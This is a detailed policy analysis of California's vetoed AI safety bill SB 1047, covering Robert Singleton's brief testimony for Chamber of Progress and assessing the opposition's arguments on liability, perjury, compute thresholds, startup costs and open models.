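# Robert Singleton and the Chamber of Progress Case Against California's SB 1047

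## The bill, the Chamber of Progress and what Singleton said on the record

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Robert Singleton opposed it at two committee hearings that summer on behalf of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and spoke one sentence at each. The group gave its reasons in letters and web pages, which appeared under other people's names or no name. Any account of Singleton's case against the bill therefore has to distinguish what he said from what the group published.

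### What the bill required

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning AI models above a certain size, measured at first by the computing power used to train them and later also by the cost of training. It also covered some derivative models, which people make by copying or modifying an existing model, for example by training it further ("fine-tuning"). Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the duties in the version sent to the governor.

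SB 1047 would have required a developer to protect a covered model against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification after training. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, send the protocol to the state attorney general and review it every year. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable steps to make the model's actions traceable to it. An outside auditor would have checked compliance annually. The general standard was reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law, which means taking the precautions a sensible person would take in the circumstances.

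The developer also had to build in and maintain the ability to carry out a full shutdown, but only of models it still controlled. That limit mattered most for open models, usually called "open source" in the 2024 debate. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the model, and they cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" narrowly. In June, Wiener described it to an Assembly committee as a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or damage above $500 million. The final text counted weapons only where they caused mass casualties, and it also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It did not cover misinformation, discrimination or deepfakes. Kohler reported that when critics objected to this, Wiener answered that other bills dealt with many of those problems.

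The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sought damages, court orders and, in limited circumstances such as actual harm to a person or property, civil penalties. The attorney general would have had to consider how good the developer's protocol and precautions were. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), an imminent threat to public safety could also have led to liability. The bill did not require a license, and Wiener told the Assembly committee that developers would not have to ask the government's permission to build or release a model.

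Several other provisions were less disputed. The bill required developers to report safety incidents and protected whistleblowers among their employees and contractors. It also required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were. Another provision dealt with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in a late-August press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, that the bill "would also establish" the cluster. Opponents complained the same week that amendments had reduced it to a feasibility study. Kohler's wording, "measures to promote the development" of a cluster, is closer to the opponents' reading than to Wiener's.

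Three organizations sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth movement for AI regulation.

### How the text changed

The bill Newsom vetoed differed a good deal from the one Wiener introduced. The first version centered on "hazardous capability", a model's ability to cause catastrophic damage. A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that its model had no such capability. Later drafts called this the limited duty exemption. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have received developers' certifications and issued guidance.

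CalChamber (2024) reported that the determination was still in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it in early April. CalChamber is the California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill and has no connection with Chamber of Progress.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | State of the text |
|---|---|---|
| February | Wiener introduces the bill | Hazardous capability, positive safety determination, Frontier Model Division |
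| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee hearing | Developers still have to make the determination before training |
| Spring, before 18 June | Wiener's amendments | Focus on models costing at least $100 million to train |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | Limited duty exemption removed; the Division gains power to change the threshold for covered models |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Developer liability, which the Privacy Committee had left to this committee, and whistleblower terms under discussion |
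| August | Amendments before the final votes | Frontier Model Division and perjury penalties removed; "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance"; less enforcement before harm occurs |
| 28–29 August | Assembly and then Senate pass the bill | Final text |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The Los Angeles Times reported the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office reported it as 49 to 15. The two published counts probably differ because Assembly members may add their votes after the roll call.

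The June and August rows matter most for judging the opposition. An objection to the positive safety determination rested on a fair reading of the bill in March but no longer applied by July. Likewise, an objection to criminal penalties for perjury was a fair reading until the August amendments.

### The Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress describes itself as a center-left coalition on technology policy. It is funded by the industry it speaks for. In *Testimony of Robert Singleton*, a written statement to Illinois legislators about a different bill, Singleton (2024) named Google, Snap and Amazon among the group's corporate partners and added that partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions". The group repeated that assurance in its press release *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), where it also wrote that it does not speak for individual partner companies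 and keeps to its principles when partners disagree.

Google, one of the group's large partners, opposed SB 1047 in its own right, as did Meta and OpenAI. That agreement does not show that Google set the group's position. Funding could still have influenced the position, despite the assurance about votes and vetoes. A reader can reasonably treat the group as an industry advocate with a stake in the outcome and still judge its arguments on their merits.

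The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill from the beginning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of an early version attributed the opposition to "the Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations". Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later listed the group alongside CalChamber and TechNet, another technology trade association.

Singleton was the group's Director of Policy and Public Affairs for California and the western United States, a job that covered far more than AI. CalMatters' *Robert Singleton*, an index of appearances before the legislature, lists bills on ticket sellers, airport security lanes, insurance for shared cars, payments to news publishers and children's use of social media. On 2 July 2024, Singleton made a second appearance on SB 1047 and also testified on ticket sales and social media addiction.

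### Singleton's two appearances

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee heard the bill on 18 June 2024. Singleton's full statement, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), was "Robert Singleton with Chamber of Progress, also respectfully opposed."

Singleton's remarks were brief because of the hearing's rules. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two main witnesses, who had two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position at the microphone, but could submit longer testimony in writing. The main witnesses for the bill were Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber spoke against it, citing regulatory uncertainty and liability. The other opposition witness, a speaker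 unnamed in the transcript from a San Diego company that processes weather data, discussed the effect on small companies.

Singleton came ninth in the line that followed, between representatives of the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Bay Area Council, a business group. Some speakers departed from the format. Chris Nicholson, a machine learning engineer, mentioned using AI tools to place nurses in nursing homes during the pandemic before registering opposition. Singleton added no such remarks. The committee then passed the amended bill by eight votes to none, with three members not voting, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024), and sent it to the Judiciary Committee.

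At the Assembly Judiciary Committee hearing on 2 July, Singleton again gave one sentence of opposition. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that the chair, Ash Kalra, had opened the day with nearly the same rules as before. Each side could have two main witnesses, who got about two minutes each, and everyone else could give only their name, organization and position.

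Singleton has no known remarks on SB 1047 from the Senate hearings of April 2024, and no known op-ed, press statement or social media post on the bill. Singleton may still have appeared briefly in the Senate, since CalMatters counts 14 appearances by Singleton in the session and the nine most recent go back only to 23 April. Such an appearance would probably add little, because at the Senate Judiciary hearing on 2 April the chair, Thomas Umberg, limited everyone except the main witnesses to name, affiliation and position. Umberg called this "me too" testimony, according to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

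### What Singleton said about a different set of rules

Singleton made a longer statement on AI regulation five weeks before the June hearing, though it was not about SB 1047. On 15 May 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency held a public session in Fresno on draft rules for automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal information to replace or substantially support a human decision, such as a tool that screens job applicants. The draft would have given consumers rights to opt out of some uses and to learn about them. The agency's transcript, *Pre-Rulemaking Stakeholder Session* (2024), shows that Singleton spoke twice, partly from prepared remarks and partly, in Singleton's words, "off the cuff".

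Singleton began the improvised part by asking whether a business that rewards customers for sharing their data is punishing those who opt out. Banning such rewards would end frequent-flyer programs and similar schemes, while allowing them would create a preferred class of consumers willing to give up their privacy. He called this a personal concern and said the draft had not addressed it.

Singleton then discussed the cost of compliance, saying that Google might manage several layers of rules, but two people building an app in a garage could need a compliance attorney and an auditor. He had once worked at a startup that helped businesses and cities measure and reduce their carbon footprints, and he said such a company could not offer its core service if people withheld their data.

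In the prepared remarks, Singleton asked the agency to set its proposal aside. He argued that forced disclosure of how decision tools work would expose business strategy to competitors. He also said that legislators were considering similar policies, which might leave developers unsure who regulated them, and that the agency should wait at least until the legislative session ended. Asking the agency to let the legislature go first did not commit him to supporting whatever the legislature produced.

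The last part dealt most directly with the technology at issue in SB 1047. Singleton said that the most sophisticated frontier models take in billions of pieces of data and that it is often very hard to trace how a given input shaped an output. A new agency would struggle to hire people who could do this, because by Singleton's estimate an average AI developer earned at least $350,000 a year. Singleton also worried that if many people opted out of training data, the resulting systems would be biased toward those who had stayed in.

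These remarks are good evidence that Singleton worried about small companies and doubted regulators' technical capacity, but weak evidence of Singleton's view of SB 1047. That bill dealt with catastrophic harm from a few very large models and did not give consumers a right to opt out.

### Who signed the group's documents

The arguments against SB 1047 itself come from three main documents, none of which bears Singleton's name.

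The earliest is a letter of 11 March 2024 to Umberg and the Senate Judiciary Committee (Chamber of Progress, 2024). Todd O'Boyle signed it as the group's Senior Director for Technology Policy. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* also quoted a statement he made for the group at the end of the bill's passage through the legislature.

The second is a campaign page, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It has no date or named author, though it quotes an analysis by Jess Miers, the group's legal counsel. The page attacks the certification that a model has no hazardous capability and the perjury penalty behind it, so it addresses the bill as it stood before the June amendments, which gives a rough date.

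The third document is a letter asking Newsom for a veto. No individual signed it. The eight signatories were Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council, NetChoice, TechFreedom, the R Street Institute, Engine and Context Fund. The copy in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is dated 27 August, while NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) gives only the month. Chamber of Progress announced the letter on 28 August, as the Assembly was preparing to vote, so the coalition asked for the veto before the bill had passed. Of the three documents, only this letter responds to the August amendments.

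Singleton signed full written arguments on other bills, including the Illinois testimony. The most likely explanation for the different pattern on SB 1047 is an ordinary division of labor, in which O'Boyle's technology policy staff wrote the case and Singleton, as the group's California representative, registered it in Sacramento.

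## Whether developers could know and meet their legal duties

Chamber of Progress argued that the bill required knowledge no developer could have. In the group's March letter, Todd O'Boyle wrote that developers would have to judge a model's dangers "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". They would also have to allow for changes that outsiders might make later, and they would face legal action if they judged wrongly. On its campaign page, the group also warned of criminal penalties, because a company officer would have to sign a certification under penalty of perjury, a crime that carries up to four years in prison in California.

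The argument is strongest when these points are combined. A company can promise to run a test, but it cannot honestly swear to the result before the system exists, and it knows even less about what other people will do with that system. A careful officer would therefore refuse to sign, and the company would not build the model. O'Boyle predicted that this provision alone would halt development of covered models, and suggested that this was its purpose.

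### Judging a model before training it

The early text gave good grounds for the complaint. A developer had to make a positive safety determination before training a model, and that determination had to rule out anything close to a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, also called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". It quoted CalChamber's description of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had passed.

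CalChamber overstated the trap, because the determination gave developers an exemption and was not a condition for training a model. The summary at the head of the April version, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it first met requirements such as being able to shut the model down. It then had to certify its compliance every year. If O'Boyle was right that the determination was "effectively impossible", no developer could have used the exemption and every covered model would have carried the full set of duties, but training could have continued.

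Wiener accepted the removal of the exemption on 18 June. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to have the protections, the shutdown capability and the written protocol, including its testing procedure, in place before training. They had to assess the model itself later, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. At the June hearing, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber still called the pre-training duties impossible. But a developer can write a test plan for an untrained model, and could revise it at the yearly review as the model's capabilities changed. The amendments therefore resolved the March objection about timing.

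### Answering for other people's changes

O'Boyle's letter quoted a clause that counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". He read this as making developers liable for whatever third parties did. The clause only covered how to measure a capability, which was by what skilled testers could draw out of the model. Developers' exposure to third parties' actions came from a separate duty not to release a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it, or a derivative of it, to cause critical harm. The June amendments deleted the clause about experts but kept a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

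The committee's staff provided better evidence for O'Boyle's worry than he did. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 computing operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 required for a model to be covered. Beyond that point, the copy counted as a new model, and whoever had modified it became responsible.

Staff compared this threshold with leaked and possibly unreliable figures indicating that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, fine-tuning on one 65-millionth as much data as the original training used could alter a model, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. Staff wrote that "it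 is not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range.

The amendments did not solve this problem. The June version let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027. The final text gave that job to another agency, kept the same starting figure, and added a $10 million cost test, which created a new ambiguity. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a "covered model derivative", because both definitions required a higher cost. The drafters probably meant the original developer to stay responsible for cheaply modified copies, and a cautious company would have assumed so. The change to reasonable care made the duty lighter, but it was still difficult to foresee other people's modifications.

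According to the CalMatters transcript of the 2 July hearing, Laura Bennett of CalChamber compared the bill to a rule requiring designers of powerful engines to certify that nobody could misuse an engine to build a dangerous car. The designers would then be automatically liable for any harm, even if the engine had no defect. Wiener accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that someone who crashes a plane into a building is responsible for it, but manufacturers must still follow safety protocols that reduce the risk of failure or misuse.

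Bennett's version assumed that the bill required a guarantee and imposed automatic liability, but it did neither. Wiener's reply also left out a difference between testing engines and testing AI models. Engine makers test mainly for defects, using methods developed over decades. Much of SB 1047 concerned people deliberately misusing a model that worked as designed, and methods of testing for that were new.

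### Perjury

Wiener told the July hearing that the perjury clause was a standard one, like those on driver's license applications and tax returns. He said it made deliberate lies a crime, but not mistakes. He called the talk of prison a scare tactic and asked opponents to stop it.

Wiener had made a similar argument the day before in a letter about public comments by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. In its reply of 2 August, the firm said Wiener had called it "misleading" to claim that the bill would impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on startups and their founders (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, conceded that Wiener was generally right that perjury requires purposeful conduct. More precisely, he wrote, California law requires willfulness, meaning a willingness to commit the act and knowledge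 of the relevant facts.

Ramaswamy objected mainly to the sworn statements officers would have to make. They would have to forecast the nature and size of the harms a model might cause, and the risk that the company's own protocol would fail to prevent them. Officers would have to decide which risks to mention, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable one, which would make the certifications less informative.

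Wiener's legal argument was stronger. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not a lie, so the campaign page wrongly suggested that failing to imagine a harm could lead to a perjury charge. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* also disputed the jail claim, which the startup accelerator Y Combinator had helped to spread. Ramaswamy's point about defensive paperwork is sounder, because it holds even if prosecutors never bring a case.

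The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, but a senior officer still had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general containing the same two forecasts, so the problem of defensive paperwork remained. The final text also exempted safety protocols and audit reports held by the attorney general from public records requests, which addressed another of Ramaswamy's complaints.

### The phishing email and the wastewater plant

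The campaign page illustrated the perjury objection with an example from Dean Ball, a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. In it, an attacker wants to break into a city's wastewater treatment plant. The attacker writes all the malicious code himself but speaks broken English, so he asks a model such as ChatGPT for a professional email that appears to come from the plant's IT director. The email tricks staff into giving up their passwords. Ball asked how the developer could have known what the email was for, and warned of a perjury investigation. He compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had driven a Mustang.

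SB 1047 would not have covered the ChatGPT of 2024, since committee staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of the required computing power. The example would therefore apply only to a larger successor, and only if the attack on one plant caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, which the bill required for a critical harm.

Even then, Ball's case probably fell outside the version of the bill in print before the June hearing. That version covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and the attacker could have used a smaller model or asked a fluent speaker to write the email. The June amendments replaced this condition with a narrower exclusion for harms from publicly accessible information. This made Ball's example somewhat more plausible, because a newly written email does not clearly fit that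 exclusion and the amended bill covered harms that a model merely "enabled". The developer would still have faced a civil suit only for breaking one of its own duties, such as failing to put reasonable safeguards in place. Perjury would have required an officer to lie knowingly in the certification, and the attacker's crime would not show that anyone had done so.

The final text would have protected the developer much better. A cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out or gave "precise instructions" for it, and the model had to have "materially enabled" the harm. An email from a fake IT director would hardly meet those conditions, though a clause covering other harms of comparable severity left some room to argue otherwise. The attorney general could also have sought civil penalties for damage far below $500 million, but only if the developer's own violation had caused it. The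 plant's owner could have tried to sue for negligence under any version of the bill or without it.

### Lawsuits and ordinary tort law

That last possibility was central to Wiener's defense. According to CalMatters, he said at the June hearing that he had resisted pressure to require a license, let private parties sue and impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it acted reasonably. In July he added that the attorney general lacked the staff to sue widely and had filed very few cases under the state's housing laws.

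The final text supports Wiener's claims about the license, strict liability and who could sue, except that employees harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could ask a court for temporary relief.

Wiener overstated the protection for developers. He told the June committee that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, and that a developer who had done the safety evaluation was protected. But according to the committee's summary, the June text allowed remedies for "harm" or an imminent threat to public safety, and did not require a catastrophe. Both the June text and the final one also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever tests the developer had run. The clause on court orders in the final text did not require harm. A company that tested in good faith and misjudged the result could still have been taken to court over whether it had used reasonable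 care.

Wiener also called the bill's liability "dramatically narrower" than existing tort law, under which anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue for compensation. Joe Patterson, the privacy committee's vice chair, asked whether the bill would therefore stop other lawsuits. Wiener said it would not, and that tort law would continue as before. The bill's final text confirms this in two places.

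The concession weakens the comparison. The bill's liability was narrower than tort liability but would have been added to it, increasing a developer's total exposure. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, civil penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

Ramaswamy argued that developers' existing legal exposure was smaller than Wiener implied, because contracts between software companies and their users often block negligence claims for purely financial loss. That matters in disputes with customers but much less in a catastrophe, where most victims would have signed no contract and would have suffered physical harm. Wiener himself said the law on third-party misuse of models was probably "a little unsettled".

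Patterson returned to the subject in July and asked why the bill needed the attorney general if people could already sue. Wiener answered that the bill made the harms that lead to tort suits less likely by defining in advance a responsibility to test the model. This is a better defense than the comparison of sizes, because SB 1047 would have specified some precautions beforehand, while a negligence case settles what a company should have done only after someone is hurt.

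### The free-speech claim

The campaign page also called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. It argued that computer code is speech, and cited two Supreme Court cases, *Reno v. ACLU*, about indecent material on the internet, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, about violent video games. Neither case decided whether a state may require safety tests for software because of what the software can do. A closer precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order addressed what the program did.

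The prior restraint claim is weak as the page put it. SB 1047 required no official approval, including for writing code or training models. The claim would have been more serious if the attorney general had sought a court order against publishing an open model, because a judge would then have had to decide whether trained parameters are speech. Ramaswamy argued in a long legal letter that the bill burdened interstate commerce and was too vague, but did not call it a prior restraint. No court ruled on the question because the governor vetoed the bill.

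### Voluntary promises and reasonable care

Supporters answered the charge that the duties were impossible by pointing out that the large laboratories had already promised similar testing, first at the White House and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ari Kagan, testifying for one of the bill's sponsors, named Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that had made promises in Seoul. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no position on legislation, told the June hearing that such testing took a matter of weeks for existing models, but that many methods were still emerging.

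In July, Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opposition witnesses whether voluntary promises were enough, and whether they had signed any. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and company founder, did not answer the second question. He said the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He argued that the state should instead fund research into public benchmarks, and that the pressure to score well would lead developers to make their models safer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied that promises were unreliable, noting that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team.

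The promises are good evidence that companies could test their models, but much weaker evidence that they could know what the law required. A company making a voluntary promise chooses the test, decides what counts as passing and can change its mind. Under SB 1047, a court could have found after a disaster that the test was inadequate. Patterson recognized this difference, saying he favored testing and reporting but worried that the penalties were too heavy for tests that were not yet in place.

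The August change to a standard of reasonable care, a much more familiar test, narrowed this gap. The July text had required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and Ramaswamy complained that the only guidance on that term was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty and probably less rigor on safety. The final text also listed factors a court should consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. Common industry practice would have helped define the duty, though none of the factors was conclusive.

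Developers would still have had to wait for detailed instructions. With the Frontier Model Division gone, the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue guidance and binding audit rules. But annual audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, and civil penalties could apply to harm from the same date, so companies could have spent up to a year answerable for duties the state had not yet explained.

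## Whether the bill would hurt startups and open models

Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill would protect large AI companies from new competitors. In the March letter, O'Boyle wrote that it gave "special treatment" to the largest existing models and to the derivative models built on them, so fewer newcomers would train their own models. On its campaign page, the group described derivative models as "favored by large companies" and gave the example of incident reporting, which the bill would have required of whoever trained the original model, even for incidents involving a derivative.

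The early text exempted derivative models from most duties, which helped startups more than O'Boyle acknowledged. The exemption applied to companies that adapted someone else's model. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that many startups do this because they cannot afford to train a large model. The campaign page itself called frontier models the tools that startups use "to build the next great application". The incumbents' existing models fell outside the bill only because they were too small, and the bill would have covered their larger successors.

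A drafting error that O'Boyle did not mention gave his complaint a better basis. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that a derivative model did not need a different owner from the original. A developer could train a large model, copy it unchanged onto other machines and claim the exemption for the copy. Only a company rich enough to train a covered model could have used this loophole. The June amendments closed it by making developers responsible for their covered models and the derivatives.

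Supporters replied that the bill applied only to the largest developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, which is hard to explain if it protected them from competition. They evidently did not expect to gain overall, though the bill could still have hurt their smaller rivals more than it hurt them. Chamber of Progress takes money from Google and Amazon, which is a reason for caution when it speaks for startups against incumbents. The argument about derivative models is also weak, because it is wrong about who benefited from the exemption.

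### Which companies the thresholds reached

The bill's main threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. As introduced, it also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. A startup that found a way to train a powerful model with less computing might have met that test, so concern about startups was reasonable in March.

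Wiener then added a cost condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The limits for fine-tuned models changed more often.

| Version (2024) | Newly trained model covered if it used | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced in February | More than 10^26 operations, or was expected to perform similarly | Derivative model, exempt from most duties |
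| In print before the 18 June hearing | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Derivative model unless fine-tuning took over 25% of the original's computing power |
| After the 18 June hearing | The same | Counted as a new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text | The same | Counted as a new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if they also cost over $10 million |

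The California Legislature's final text counted only computing power, not salaries, toward the training cost, and priced it at average cloud rates when training began. Unlike the computing limits, the dollar amounts could only rise with inflation unless the legislature amended the law.

That text covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A startup that trained a new model for $20 million would therefore have had no duties, even if prices had fallen so far that $20 million bought that many operations.

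A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered open model would also have had no duties. The bill would have counted it as a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

A startup that spent $12 million on fine-tuning would have had different obligations depending on how much computing power it used. If it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, it would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. At 2024 prices, the startup would probably have stayed below the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, $12 million would have bought about 1.2 × 10^25, or 40 percent of the threshold. Lower computing prices could later have brought such a startup under the bill.

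In the August letter from Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy disputed the claim that the bill spared startups, writing that even young AI companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. He cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but such money may also pay for staff and for several models, whereas the bill counted the computing cost of training one. He also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. That was wrong even under the July text, which put the duties on developers and treated people who modified a model as developers only if they did a large amount of fine-tuning.

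He was right that a startup can have a large budget. Kohler called Anthropic an AI startup and noted that the bill would regulate it. Wiener's assurance therefore held for small companies but not for every company that calls itself a startup.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* identifies a different flaw in the cost condition. Computing gets cheaper quickly, so the first company to train a model of a given size might pay more than $100 million and stay regulated permanently, while a competitor could train an equally large model six months later for less and have no duties. The criticism is fair, but it supports the opposite conclusion from O'Boyle's, because such a rule burdens whoever reaches a given size first, usually an incumbent, and spares those who follow.

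### What compliance would have cost

Chris Painter of METR said at the June hearing that the weeks-long safety tests cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions, depending on the company and its methods, according to CalMatters. On a $100 million training run, a $200,000 test would add 0.2 percent and a $9 million test would add 9 percent, in line with Painter's own summary of a single-digit percentage.

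The share would have been larger for a company that became a developer through fine-tuning. If the startup spending $12 million had met the computing condition, the same $200,000 test would have added less than 2 percent to its costs, and the $9 million test 75 percent. Painter's estimate also left out the annual audit, security measures and legal advice. Ramaswamy said that large software companies already employ lawyers for such work, while startups would have to hire outside counsel. On the campaign page, Jess Miers wrote that new developers would have to pay for compliance long before they knew whether their product was viable.

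Both objections are sound for a company that can barely afford to develop a covered model, but few companies were in that position in 2024. The bill would have imposed no direct costs on the much larger number of companies below its thresholds.

The bill was also supposed to help smaller developers. The March letter called CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, "commendable", although O'Boyle thought the rest of the bill outweighed it. That help shrank as the bill advanced. The June text required the state's Department of Technology to create the cluster. The final text only required a 14-member consortium to design it and to report on its likely cost and possible funding by January 2026. The consortium would have started work only if the legislature budgeted money for it.

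The June text also required cloud operators and developers of covered models to publish uniform prices. Wiener told the committee that open pricing of computing power would give startups a chance to access it. The final text dropped this requirement.

### Companies that build on other people's models

Most small companies would never have trained a covered model, so they had more reason to worry about the large models they used. In June, the founder of the San Diego weather company acknowledged that the bill would not cover his company's own model, but said that rules for the most powerful models "trickle down" by reducing investment. He said small companies could not build on a large model that might be shut down because of someone else's misuse. Daylami of CalChamber added that liability would discourage companies from building large models, and that a shutdown could cut off harmless products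 along with dangerous ones.

The final text offered little protection against such a loss of service. It would have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but not how it would affect ordinary business customers. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a model taken offline. But the developer would have set its own shutdown conditions in its safety protocol. Companies that rent access to a model already risk the supplier changing or withdrawing it. The bill would have added to that risk, but neither opposition witness estimated by how much.

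The founder also feared that his company might one day spend $100 million on training and then be liable if an arsonist used its forecast to choose a dry day. The bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information would usually cover a forecast of dry weather, so such liability was unlikely.

### What publishers of open models would have faced

The argument that developers would withhold models was strongest for open models. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that smaller companies had access to many advanced models only because bigger companies had released them. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing them if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. Bloomberg Law reported that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, argued that a publisher has little or no control over a model after someone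 downloads it. Meta's open model, Llama, had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who supported the bill, agreed that nobody can recall an open model, but he argued that developers should therefore deal with the risks before release. His op-ed *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), which Wiener's office helped to arrange, gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but the model was already public. Bengio acknowledged that compliance would take more than "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024.

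The two sides therefore agreed on the central fact but disagreed about who should bear the risk. Lofgren worried that companies would keep useful models to themselves, while Bengio worried that nobody could take back dangerous models once they were released.

Wiener's amendments mostly solved the shutdown problem. Before the June hearing, the bill's text was meant to exempt open models by describing the kind of license they use, but CalChamber found the wording hard to interpret. The June amendments required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, this already excluded most downloaded copies. However, the definition of shutdown also listed "a covered model" without mentioning control.

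Wiener (2024) wrote on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that the amendments had made the limit "crystal clear". Ramaswamy replied that they had not, and he was right about the wording, which lacked a condition that the final text included.

The change also answered much of an objection from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had argued, as Kohler reported, that other developers would hesitate to build on a model that might be shut down. That concern now applied mainly to models that a developer hosted itself. Very large users were an exception, because cloud operators had to be able to shut down the machines of any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the customer was running an open one.

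Wiener also promised that developers would not be liable for models that someone else had heavily modified. Before the June hearing, the bill's text ended the original developer's responsibility once fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computing power. A fixed limit then replaced that rule. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the old threshold was 2.5 × 10^25, close to the new limit. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, the old threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, so the fixed limit ended the developer's responsibility after much less fine-tuning.

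In August, Wiener added the $10 million condition to protect people who fine-tune open models. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments also clarified that a person fine-tuning a model had to do the full threshold amount alone to count as a developer. Otherwise, someone could have counted as one after making a small change to a model that others had already modified extensively.

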